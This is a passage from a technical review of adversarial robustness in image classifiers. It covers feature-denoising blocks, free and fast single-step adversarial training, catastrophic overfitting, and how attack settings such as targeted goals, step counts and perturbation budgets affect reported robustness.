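The blocks helped about as much on clean images as on attacked ones. If they mainly removed adversarial noise, one would expect a larger gain under attack. After 2,000 attack steps, the network with blocks kept 65.2% of its clean accuracy, slightly more than the 62.9% kept without them. But most of the gain could come from the network being a better classifier overall.

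The gain in clean accuracy depends on adversarial training, though. After ordinary training, ResNet-152 reached 78.91% without the blocks and 79.08% with them, and Xie and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. They took this as a sign that the blocks are especially useful when there is adversarial noise to suppress. Alternatively, attacked images may be harder to learn, so the network benefits more from any improvement to its architecture. A shallower ResNet-50, which has more room to improve, did gain 0.7 points from the blocks in ordinary training.

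Adversarial training had a much larger effect than the denoising blocks. The best earlier claim was 27.9% accuracy under a ten-step attack, reported by Kannan and colleagues. Under a similar attack, Xie and colleagues reached 49.7% with a ResNet-101 and no blocks. The deeper ResNet-152 added 2.8 points and the blocks another 3.2, out of a total difference of 27.8 points between the two papers' best results. The remaining 21.8 points reflect several changes together, including a different network, longer training attacks and batches without clean images.

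### Removing and replacing parts

Adding blocks adds parameters and layers, which might help by themselves. To check this, Xie and colleagues trained two control networks. One had four "null" blocks, which kept the 1 × 1 convolution and the skip connection but had no filter. The other had four extra bottleneck blocks, the standard three-layer units of a ResNet, which brought the total to 164 layers.

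Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, every type of filter did better than both controls and the plain ResNet-152. The null block has the same number of learned parameters as the blocks with mean, median or dot-product filters, so extra parameters cannot explain why those blocks did better. The Gaussian form did best, but only slightly better than the dot-product form.

These controls are good evidence that filtering matters, but they do not show that it works by removing noise. Non-local means also lets every position use information from the whole image, which neither control does. A more direct test would compare non-local means with a layer that also uses information from the whole image but does not smooth the features.

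The block's 1 × 1 convolution and skip connection were both essential. Removing the convolution lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 52.1% after 10 attack steps and from 45.5% to 36.8% after 100. The 10-step result is slightly below that of a ResNet-152 with no denoising blocks. Without the skip connection, the loss did not decrease and training failed, evidently because filtering alone loses too much information.

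### Resistance to transferred examples

Xie and colleagues also tested the networks on examples from the five best attacks of the 2017 contest, using all-or-nothing scoring. They set ε = 32, although they had trained the networks at ε = 16.

| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No blocks | 43.1% |
| Four null blocks | 44.1% |
| Four blocks with 3 × 3 filters (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6% to 44.4% |
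| Four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
| Four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| A Gaussian block after every residual block | 49.5% |

The null blocks account for 1.0 of the 3.3 points that the four Gaussian blocks added. The 3 × 3 filters did no better than the null blocks, although they had helped against white-box attacks. Only non-local filtering improved results in both settings.

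The last network in the table has 50 denoising blocks. To make it trainable, the team used 2 × 2 max pooling to shrink the maps being averaged, which keeps the largest of every four values and cuts the number of weights to a quarter. The network gained 6.4 points over the plain network, but the team reported no control with 50 null blocks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from filtering.

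The CAAD winner also had a denoising block after every residual block, but it was a 101-layer ResNeXt. Against a 100-step white-box attack, it was about five percentage points less accurate than the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks. The training settings also differed slightly, so the comparison is weak evidence about how many blocks are best.

### Why the blocks differ from a cleaner in front of the classifier

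TSAIL's pixel denoiser failed completely once attackers computed gradients through it. The denoising block is also differentiable, so a white-box attacker can do the same to it. The two defenses differ in the attacks used to train them.

TSAIL computed its training attacks once, on classifiers without the denoiser, so the denoiser learned to undo those particular perturbations. An attacker who included the denoiser in the gradient computation could find perturbations it had not been trained on.

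Adversarial training computes new attacks for every batch against the whole network, including the current denoising blocks. If a block learns to remove one kind of perturbation, the next attack uses gradients through that block to search for another kind. The block can lastingly reduce the loss only by helping against perturbations designed to get past it. The layers around the block also adjust to it, whereas TSAIL's classifier stayed fixed.

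Xie and colleagues contrasted their results with the failure of pixel denoising and suggested that feature denoising makes networks harder to fool. But their comparison changes two things, because their filters work on features instead of pixels and are also trained against attacks that target them. The second change probably matters more, since a plain ResNet-152 with the same training kept 39.2% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack. The paper reports only clean accuracy for networks with denoising blocks and ordinary training, so it gives no evidence that the blocks provide robustness by themselves.

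Training with a multi-step attack can still produce misleading gradients, as logit pairing had shown. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues checked for this in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), using an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. It left the denoising network with 63.7% accuracy on 1,000 images, while their gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to between 43% and 56%. This gives no sign of gradient masking, but the check is weak because the gradient-estimating attack did little damage to any of the networks, including a plain one.

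### Did the gain hold up?

Zoran and colleagues compared the denoising network with a ResNet-152 trained on 30-step attacks and with their own attention model. All the attacks were targeted PGD at ε = 16.

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 63.6% | 53.3% | 39.6% | 36.2% |
| Denoising network | 66.0% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Attention model | 64.6% | 55.1% | 47.2% | 46.1% |

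The denoising network's scores are close to the original ones, so its robustness to targeted attacks was real. After 1,000 steps it leads the plain network by 7.2 points, twice the lead in the original paper. But the plain network here did worse than the original baseline, which scored 39.2% even after 2,000 steps, so differences in training probably explain much of the wider gap.

The attention model takes a similar idea further. A ResNet turns the image into a 28 × 28 grid of features, and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, processes this grid 16 times. On each pass, it computes a weighted average over all positions and uses the result to set the weights for the next pass. The model was slightly less accurate than the denoising network against a ten-step attack but more accurate against attacks of 100 steps or more. In versions trained with a ten-step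 attack to save compute, increasing the number of passes from 2 to 16 raised accuracy against a 1,000-step attack from 34.0% to 38.7% without adding parameters. Averaging over the whole image seems to help, whether or not "denoising" is the right explanation.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) report a less favorable result in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. They trained ResNet-152 with and without denoising blocks at ε = 4, using 30-step attacks. Accuracy under an untargeted attack was 38.9% with the blocks and 39.7% without. On clean images, it was 69.7% with the blocks and 69.2% without. They tested only 1,000 images, so the difference under attack is eight images and could easily be chance. Still, the test showed no sign of a three-point gain, which should probably have been visible even with this few images.

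The budget was a quarter of the original one, so this result does not refute the gain at ε = 16. Smaller perturbations may leave less noise to filter. At ε = 16, Qin and colleagues tested the published networks instead of training new ones. Targeted attacks succeeded on 38.0% of images against the network with denoising blocks and 40.0% against the one without. Under untargeted attacks, both networks classified less than 8% of images correctly.

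Qin and colleagues got a larger improvement at ε = 4 by changing the training loss. Their method finds the perturbation where the loss differs most from a linear estimate and penalizes the size of that difference. The network reached 47.0% accuracy after training with only two attack steps per update, which took 7 hours instead of 36. At ε = 16, however, it did no better than the other networks under attack and lost more clean accuracy.

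Other tests do not isolate the effect of the denoising blocks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* compared the denoising network with seven other ImageNet models and concluded that adversarially trained models were the most robust, but none of the seven was the same network without the blocks. Overall, the evidence supports a modest gain from the blocks at ε = 16 and no detectable gain at ε = 4. Most of the evidence for the gain at ε = 16 comes from the original team.

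### Later ways to filter features

Later methods mostly decide which channels to trust instead of averaging over positions. CAS and *CIFS* (2021) suppress channels that seem to respond to the attack. To choose them, each CIFS module makes a preliminary prediction of the image's class, which gives an attacker a second target. The paper therefore tests attacks with the combined loss

L(final prediction) + β · L(preliminary predictions)

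The evaluation uses seven values of β, from zero to infinity, and reports the lowest accuracy. When β is infinite, the attack targets the modules instead of the final prediction. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) reports that CAS usually improves robustness but fails when the attack concentrates on its modules, and can make a network less robust. CIFS still improved robustness in these tests.

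Newer modules are designed to repair unreliable features instead of discarding them. FSR separates robust features from non-robust ones and adjusts the non-robust ones, and FTA2C (2026) refines this by aligning the features of clean and attacked images. FPCM adjusts the balance between coarse and fine detail, and EMFF (2025) estimates how uncertain the features are.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare these modules with their own, A3, which scales channels up or down. They cite the 2018 denoising block as an early module of this kind but do not test it. The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet with standard adversarial training at ε = 8. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's set of four attacks.

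| Module | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 44.3% | 16.4% |
| CAS | 50.0% | 43.4% | 15.2% |
| CIFS | 51.3% | 43.7% | 15.7% |
| FSR | 51.5% | 45.9% | 16.6% |
| FPCM | 49.9% | 46.1% | 17.2% |
| EMFF | 51.0% | 45.8% | 17.4% |
| FTA2C | 52.0% | 45.4% | 15.3% |
| A3 | 58.7% | 47.3% | 18.3% |

Every module improves accuracy under PGD, but CAS and CIFS lower accuracy under AutoAttack on both datasets, and FTA2C does so on Tiny ImageNet. The gains also depend on the training method. On CIFAR-10, FPCM raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 points with standard adversarial training but lowers it by 2.4 points with a variant called MART. None of these tests uses full ImageNet.

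Gonçalves and colleagues also switched A3 off after training, which helps separate the module's effect from that of training. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the network scored 47.3% with the module on and 46.7% with it off, while a network trained without it scored 44.3%. Most of the three-point gain therefore came from training with the module and its extra loss terms. Switching the module on raised accuracy from 51.6% to 58.7% under 20-step PGD, but by only 0.6 points under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

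## Single-step training with random starts, 2019 onward

Xie and colleagues' multi-step training used 128 processors, which few research groups could afford. In 2019 and 2020, two teams returned to single gradient steps and, with four processors each, trained ImageNet networks that withstood multi-step attacks. Importantly, their perturbation budgets were much smaller than the 16 units used in 2016.

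### Free adversarial training

Adversarial training normally needs one backward pass to attack an image and another to update the network. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, got both gradients from the same pass:

1. Take a batch of images x and add the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch. (At the start of training, δ is zero.)
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on x + δ, and compute the gradient of the loss for the parameters and for the pixels.
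3. Update the parameters with the first gradient.
4. Add ε · sign(pixel gradient) to δ and clip the result to ±ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has served m times, then go on to the next batch.

Each image undergoes a short iterative attack, although the network changes between the attack's steps. The team used each batch m times in a row and divided the number of epochs (passes through the training images) by m to keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training. With m = 4, a nominal 92 epochs became 23.

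The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, trained and attacked at ε = 2. The attacks are untargeted PGD.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.5% | 43.4% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Free training compared less favorably at ε = 4. It took 50 hours and reached 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack. Conventional training with a two-step attack took 174 hours but reached 36.3%, and was also four points more accurate on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the gap by using free training on a ResNet-152, but that takes about 2.4 times as long as on a ResNet-50, which uses up more than half of the time saved.

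### Fast adversarial training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack did not start at the clean image. A perturbation left over from other photographs is an almost arbitrary starting point, so they tried a random one:

1. Draw a perturbation δ for each image, with every component uniformly distributed between −ε and +ε.
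2. Compute the pixel gradient at x + δ.
3. Add 1.25ε · sign(gradient) to δ and clip the result to ±ε.
4. Update the parameters on x + δ, which takes a second backward pass.

With ε = 4, a pixel whose original value is 120 might have a random start of 123. If the gradient is negative, the step of 5 moves it to 118. If the gradient is positive, the step moves it to 128, and clipping brings it back to 124.

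On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a network trained on single-step attacks that started from the clean image had 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. With a step of ε, starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4% accuracy, and starting from random noise gave 44.0%. Increasing the step to 10 units raised the random-noise result to 46.1%, but a step of 16 reduced it to 0%.

The two methods depart from the 2016 recipe in more than the starting point:

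| | 2016 | Free | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Clean image | Previous perturbation | Uniform noise within ±ε |
| Step size | ε, drawn anew for each image | Fixed ε, then clipping | 1.25ε, then clipping |
| Direction | Toward the least likely class | Away from the correct class | Away from the correct class |
| Clean images | Half of each batch | None | None |
| Backward passes per update | Two | One, shared | Two |
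| Perturbations reused | No | Yes | No |

### ImageNet results at ε = 2 and 4

Wong and colleagues ran both methods on one machine with four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. They tested each ResNet-50 against 50-step untargeted PGD, with both one and ten random starts.

| Training | ε | Clean | 1 start | 10 starts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 60.9% | 43.5% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
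| Fast | 4 | 55.5% | 30.3% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4 | 60.4% | 31.2% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

Running the attack from extra random starts hardly lowered any score, unlike in the tests of logit pairing. Fast training is about as robust as free training, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 to 5 points lower.

The time comparison somewhat overstates fast training's advantage, because only the fast runs used half-precision arithmetic, which would have cut free training to 38.8 hours. Much of the remaining gap comes from general techniques for speeding up training. Fast training made only 15 passes through the data, started with small images, and used a learning rate that rose and then fell. When Wong and colleagues applied the same techniques to free training, with about the same computation and no tuning, its robust accuracy at ε = 4 was 27.8%.

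These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones at ε = 16, which allows changes four to eight times as large. A network that scores 43% at ε = 2 could score close to zero at ε = 16. The attacker's goal also differs, since most of the earlier tests used targeted attacks.

A closer comparison is the ResNet-152 that Qin and colleagues trained with 30-step attacks at ε = 4. It scored 39.7% under their untargeted attack, while the free-trained ResNet-152 scored 36.0% under 100-step PGD. The attacks differed, so the gap is only approximate.

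### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training often goes well for many epochs and then fails within one or two. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Around epoch 23 of plain FGSM training, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

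From the training loss alone, this would look like a breakthrough. Accuracy on FGSM examples even ends up slightly above the roughly 85% that such networks reach on clean images, the same effect that Kurakin and colleagues had called label leaking.

To catch the collapse, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD, a multi-step attack, on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped. Training images are enough because the collapse affects them as well, whereas ordinary overfitting shows up only on new images. With early stopping, the network trained with attacks that started from clean images had 38.9% accuracy under PGD instead of 0%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%, compared with 83.8% for the best random-start network.

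The collapsed network has reached the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017, where the single-step attack finds a low loss although a much higher one exists nearby. They had studied networks after training, while the training curves show that a network can stay close to the robust solution for most of its training. Before the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so a single-step attack was nearly as strong as a multi-step one.

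### What does the random start do?

Wong and colleagues thought random starts help by varying the perturbations, because a network trained on plain FGSM may learn to resist only full-size changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether PGD training needs perturbation values between −ε and +ε by pushing every pixel's change out to one of those two limits before training on the examples. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the values in between were not needed. Free training also supports this, although its designers do not mention it, because a perturbation that starts at zero and moves in clipped steps of ε can only take the values −ε, 0 and +ε.

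They proposed instead that a random start shortens the perturbation. If the start and the gradient's sign disagree, the pixel ends up well inside the budget. For a step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With α = 1.25ε, this comes to about 0.89ε, or 7 units at ε = 8. The single step is more accurate over shorter distances because the loss is closer to linear there. Consistent with this, plain FGSM without a random start reached 45.4% with a step of 7 and 36.4% with a step of 8, compared with 45.6% for the random start, all with early stopping.

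A random start raises the perturbation budget at which single-step training fails, but does not prevent the failure. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest budget at which training worked from ε = 6 to ε = 9, but at ε = 10 robust accuracy was zero. Free training also collapsed at larger budgets.

### The MNIST failure of 2017

R+FGSM had also included a random step, yet the MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained on it scored only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. To find out why, Wong and colleagues varied the random start and the gradient step on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, with ten runs of each version. The first row is the 2017 method:

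| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 | 0.15 | 34.6% | 36.1 points |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5% | 32.5 points |
| Uniform within ±0.3 | 0.15 | 72.9% | 10.4 points |
| Uniform within ±0.3 | 0.30 | 86.2% | 0.8 points |

The uniform start made the biggest difference, and the longer step helped only when combined with it. The original version's results varied so much from run to run that a single result of 18.0% may have been partly bad luck.

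On MNIST, Wong and colleagues' idea about variety fits this table better than the length of the perturbation, which does not explain it. If the random signs are unrelated to the gradient, the root-mean-square change in pixel values is about 0.71ε for the 2017 version and 0.82ε for the successful version, so the shorter perturbation did worse.

Their successful networks were robust, not just difficult for PGD to attack. For a small MNIST network, they computed the exact share of images with no adversarial example within a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after multi-step training. The same computation at 0.3, the budget used in training, would have taken too long.

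### Gradient alignment

Because FGSM relies on the gradient staying the same throughout the budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much its direction changes when random noise η within the budget moves the image:

alignment = E [ cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) ) ]

A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse described above, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

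To see how this can happen, they trained a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, which also collapsed. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise, and had grown much larger than the others. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

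Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty λ · (1 − alignment) to the loss of plain FGSM training. The penalty contains a gradient, so lowering it requires differentiating a gradient, and training takes about three times as long. On CIFAR-10, the results under 50-step PGD with ten restarts were:

| Training | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
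| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

These are averages over five runs. Croce and Hein's stronger set of attacks lowered the GradAlign score at ε = 16 from 28.9% to 20.6%, a much larger drop than the three points at ε = 8. So the penalty prevents the collapse, but PGD overstates the robustness at ε = 16.

### More noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, obtained a similar effect at a third of the cost. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image instead of as part of the attack:

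1. Add uniform noise between −2ε and +2ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image and take a full step of size ε along its sign.
3. Train on the result without clipping it back to the budget.

At ε = 8, noise might move a pixel value from 120 to 131, and the gradient step might then move it to 139, which is 19 units from the original. Clipping would have cut this to 128 and removed the gradient's contribution.

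On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign without collapsing, though a few settings at the largest perturbation budgets needed retuning. The noise and the step size have to increase together. With noise up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy at ε = 8, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

The result is hard to reconcile with the theory that short perturbations are what matters, since these are longer than FGSM's. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface still stayed smooth, much as with GradAlign. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached the same remedy by simplifying GradAlign step by step. They found that they could drop the alignment penalty and keep only the noise on the image.

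### Two conflicting ImageNet experiments

Both teams also trained a few ImageNet networks. The table shows accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Team and training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion: FGSM | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| Random start | 41.1% | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| GradAlign | 41.4% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| de Jorge and colleagues: FGSM | 38.2% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
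| Random start | 36.9% | 25.1% | 16.5% |
| N-FGSM | 38.1% | 26.3% | 17.1% |

At ε = 6, the two teams disagree about which method collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted that their result contradicted their own findings on smaller datasets and that repeating ImageNet runs required too much computation. Random variation between runs could well explain the disagreement.

At ε = 2 and 4, FGSM without a random start did slightly better than the random-start version in both experiments. The success on ImageNet in 2020 was therefore probably due more to the small perturbation budgets than to the random start, although the newer recipes also differed from the 2016 recipe in architecture, labels and the share of clean images.

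### Causes and present standing

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Na and colleagues had suspected such a reversal in 2017. A penalty that keeps such images rare prevents the collapse with little extra computation, which suggests that these images contribute to the collapse.

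It is less clear why training moves toward the degenerate solution. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) observes that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share, but this loss may be a consequence of the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights. According to *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, there was still no systematic explanation in 2026.

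Remedies for catastrophic overfitting have advanced further than explanations of it. *SORA* (2026) describes families of methods that add noise or adapt the step size to each image. The method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* takes only 2% longer than plain FGSM training. A version with added noise and a consistency term comes within half a point of the best single-step methods on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark.

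In de Jorge and colleagues' tests, ten-step training outperformed every single-step method, by a margin that grew with ε. On ImageNet, neither they nor Andriushchenko and Flammarion went beyond ε = 6, so their experiments don't show whether single-step training can work at ε = 16, where it failed in 2016.

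## Later white-box tests and the attack settings behind the first claims

Among the defenses of 2016 to 2018 that survived a long white-box attack, Xie and colleagues' feature denoising network had the highest accuracy, 42.6% after 2,000 steps at ε = 16. In 2019 Qin and colleagues attacked the published network at the same ε, and it classified only 7.5% of the images correctly. The two figures are compatible because Xie and colleagues had aimed each attack at one randomly chosen class, while Qin and colleagues accepted any wrong answer.

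Several attack settings made the early defenses look more robust than they were: the attacker's goal, the number of steps and starts, the loss, the attacker's knowledge, the norm and budget, and the choice of test images. A single setting could raise accuracy by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to 75 points, depending on the defense.

### A random target in a four-class example

Suppose a network with four classes assigns a photograph of a beagle the logits 6 for beagle, 5 for basset hound, 0 for teapot and −1 for airplane. Suppose also that an attacker who stays within the budget can raise any one wrong class's logit by 3 without changing the others.

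| Attacker's goal | Beagle | Basset hound | Teapot | Airplane | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6 | 5 | 0 | −1 | Beagle |
| Teapot | 6 | 5 | 3 | −1 | Beagle |
| Airplane | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Beagle |
| Basset hound | 6 | 8 | 0 | −1 | Basset hound |
| Any wrong class | 6 | 8 | 0 | −1 | Basset hound |

An attacker who draws the target at random succeeds one time in three, so the network's expected accuracy on this image is 67%. An untargeted attacker picks the basset hound every time, so accuracy is zero. If there were 1,000 classes and the attacker could still cause only one wrong label, expected accuracy would be 99.9% under a random target and zero under an untargeted attack.

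To put this generally, let K(x) be the number of wrong classes that an attacker can make the network output for image x. For an attacker who finds every perturbation that exists,

random-target success rate = average of K(x) / 999

untargeted accuracy = share of images with K(x) = 0

An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has K(x) of at least 1, because the attacker can leave it alone.

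Qin and colleagues measured both targeted success rate and accuracy under untargeted attack on the first 1,000 validation images. At ε = 4, the targeted attack made their adversarially trained ResNet-152 predict the randomly chosen target class on only 0.5% of images. This corresponds to an average of about five reachable classes per image, a rough estimate because it rests on five successes. The untargeted attack left only 39.7% of the images correctly classified, so the targeted success rate alone would have made the network look much more robust than it was.

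At ε = 16, the attack made the denoising network predict the randomly chosen target class on 38.0% of images, compared with 40.0% for the same network without denoising blocks. On average, it could therefore push an image into roughly 380 to 400 of the 999 wrong classes. Accuracy under untargeted attack was 7.5% with the blocks and 6.3% without them, a difference of twelve images, which is too small to establish that the blocks help against an untargeted attacker.

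The two teams' tests differed in more than the attacker's goal. Qin and colleagues ran 200 steps from each of 20 random starts and used Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, instead of the gradient's sign. Changes of this kind usually lower accuracy by only a few points on a network with multi-step adversarial training, so the attacker's goal probably accounts for most of the 35-point gap.

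### Are the errors only between dog breeds?

There is a reasonable case for using targeted attacks on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues introduced them partly because an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, which poses little security risk. By this reasoning, the 7.5% score is too harsh. Xie and colleagues wrote only that they were following common protocols and did not make this argument.

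At ε = 16, the attack lowered accuracy by 59 points, from 66.8% to 7.5%. Changes from one dog breed to another could account for at most about 12 of those points, because dogs make up 120 of the 1,000 classes and 12% of the validation images.

ImageNet has other groups of similar classes, so the random-target results are a better test. Even if every class belonged to a group of 120 lookalikes, only 12% of random targets would come from the image's own group. The attack reached its random target on 38% of images, so on at least 26% of images it produced a class from outside that group.

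The argument is much stronger at ε = 4. The attack rarely reached a randomly chosen class, so most of the errors probably fell into a few classes per image, and these may well have been similar to the correct class. Qin and colleagues did not report which classes the errors fell into. Measuring how far each error was from the correct class in WordNet, the hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels, would show whether they were similar.

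How much a swap between similar classes matters also depends on how the classifier is used. Facebook AI cited evasion of its detection tools as a reason for the work on feature denoising. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter succeeds if the picture is assigned to any class the filter ignores.

Qin and colleagues themselves doubted that ε = 16 is a sensible budget. In their examples at this budget, the attack erased a curb next to a bobsled and added faint pictures to the white background. A perturbation that changes what a person sees no longer fairly tests whether a network classifies images as people do. This is a good reason to prefer smaller budgets, but defenders can't use it to support the 42.6% figure, which was measured at the same budget.

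### Steps, restarts and the loss

In Xie and colleagues' tests, the denoising network scored 13 points higher against a 10-step attack than against a 2,000-step attack, and most of that drop occurred within the first 100 steps. The effect was larger for logit pairing, where a long attack with 100 random starts lowered the released network's score on Tiny ImageNet by 28 points. Restarts alone can make very little difference. Networks from fast adversarial training lost at most 0.1 points when the attacker went from one start to ten. Restarts help the attacker most when a rough loss surface traps many of the attacks.

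The loss also affects where the attack goes. Write fᵢ for the logit of class i, pᵢ for its probability and y for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇J = Σ pᵢ (∇fᵢ − ∇f_y), summed over the wrong classes

This is a sum of the directions toward all the wrong classes, each weighted by its current probability. If the network gives the correct class a probability near one, every pᵢ in the sum is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. Qin and colleagues instead maximized f_s − f_y, where s is whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. They found that this lowered accuracy more than cross-entropy did, but gave no separate figures for the effect.

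An attack on f_s − f_y can still fail because it targets a poor choice of wrong class. In the four-class example, it starts by raising the basset hound logit. If training has made that logit hard to raise, the attack may stall at 5.5, even if targeting "teapot" from the start would have succeeded. The solution is to target each wrong class in turn and count the image as broken if any attempt succeeds. The table shows the effect on three networks of the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested by Qin and colleagues at ε = 8.

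| Training | 20 steps | 200 steps | 200 steps, every class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| Linearity penalty | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

The two longer attacks used 20 random starts. For plain adversarial training, going from 20 steps to the longer untargeted attack lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and trying every class as the target lowered it by another 5.5. Plain adversarial training ranked first under the weakest attack but last under the strongest. Switching from the first of these longer attacks to the second lowered accuracy by only about one point for TRADES and about two for the network trained with the team's linearity penalty, but the linearity-penalty network kept the highest accuracy under the strongest attack.

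On ImageNet, attacking all 999 wrong classes could take several days even on 50 graphics processors, so Qin and colleagues left out that test. Their ImageNet accuracy figures are probably a little high as a result. Even Croce and Hein's faster version, which tries only nine likely classes, lowered one ImageNet model's accuracy under attack by about four points.

### Attackers who ignore the defense

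The attacker's knowledge made more difference than any other setting. With the guided denoiser, accuracy at ε = 4 was about 75% when the attacker computed gradients without the denoiser and 0% when the attacker included it.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, published in its final version as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong et al., 2020), gives similar comparisons for other defenses. The team included defenses that others had already broken, to see how they behave under different kinds of attack. Its white-box attacks approximated missing gradients and averaged random ones. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, an ordinary network behind JPEG compression kept 58.9% accuracy under iterative examples transferred from another model but only 3.2% under the white-box version of the attack. The same network scored 70.3% on the transferred examples without compression, so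 compression did not help even against those.

Randomness can also make an attack with query access look much weaker than it is. One of the tested attacks, NES, estimates the gradient by moving the image slightly in a random direction u and then in the opposite one:

estimate = [ J(x + σu) − J(x − σu) ] / (2σ) · u, averaged over 100 directions

With σ = 0.001, the attacker estimates the slope by dividing the difference between the two losses by 0.002. If the defense's randomness shifts one loss by only 0.01, the estimate is off by 5, which can easily be much larger than the real slope.

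The benchmark's clearest example is random self-ensemble, a CIFAR-10 defense that injects noise into the network and averages its predictions. It kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, 48.6% under a stronger query attack called NATTACK, and 23.5% under a white-box iterative attack with averaged gradients. On ImageNet, too, random resizing and another randomized defense did better than the other models in most query tests. Dong et al. describe such defenses as more robust to query attacks. That is true of the attacks they ran, but the white-box results suggest that much of this robustness comes from the query attacks' poor gradient estimates.

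### Norms and budgets

In Qin and colleagues' results, accuracy also depends strongly on the perturbation budget, ε. A ResNet-152 trained and attacked at ε = 4 kept 39.7% accuracy, while one trained and attacked at ε = 16 kept 6.3%. Different teams trained the two networks, but both used 30-step attacks. A paper that reports 40% at ε = 4 has therefore not made more progress than one that reports 6% at ε = 16.

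Changing the perturbation budget can reverse a comparison between models. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, TRADES was more accurate than ordinary multi-step training at a budget of about 13 units and less accurate at about 38. In another case, one team found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, while a second team found no difference. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the disagreement to the teams' different budgets.

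Euclidean distances also grow with the size of the image. If an attack changes an image's d pixel values by a root-mean-square amount r, the distance is r · √d. When r is 8/255, the distance is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 16 for a 299 × 299 color image. The benchmark's ImageNet tests therefore divide the distance by √d.

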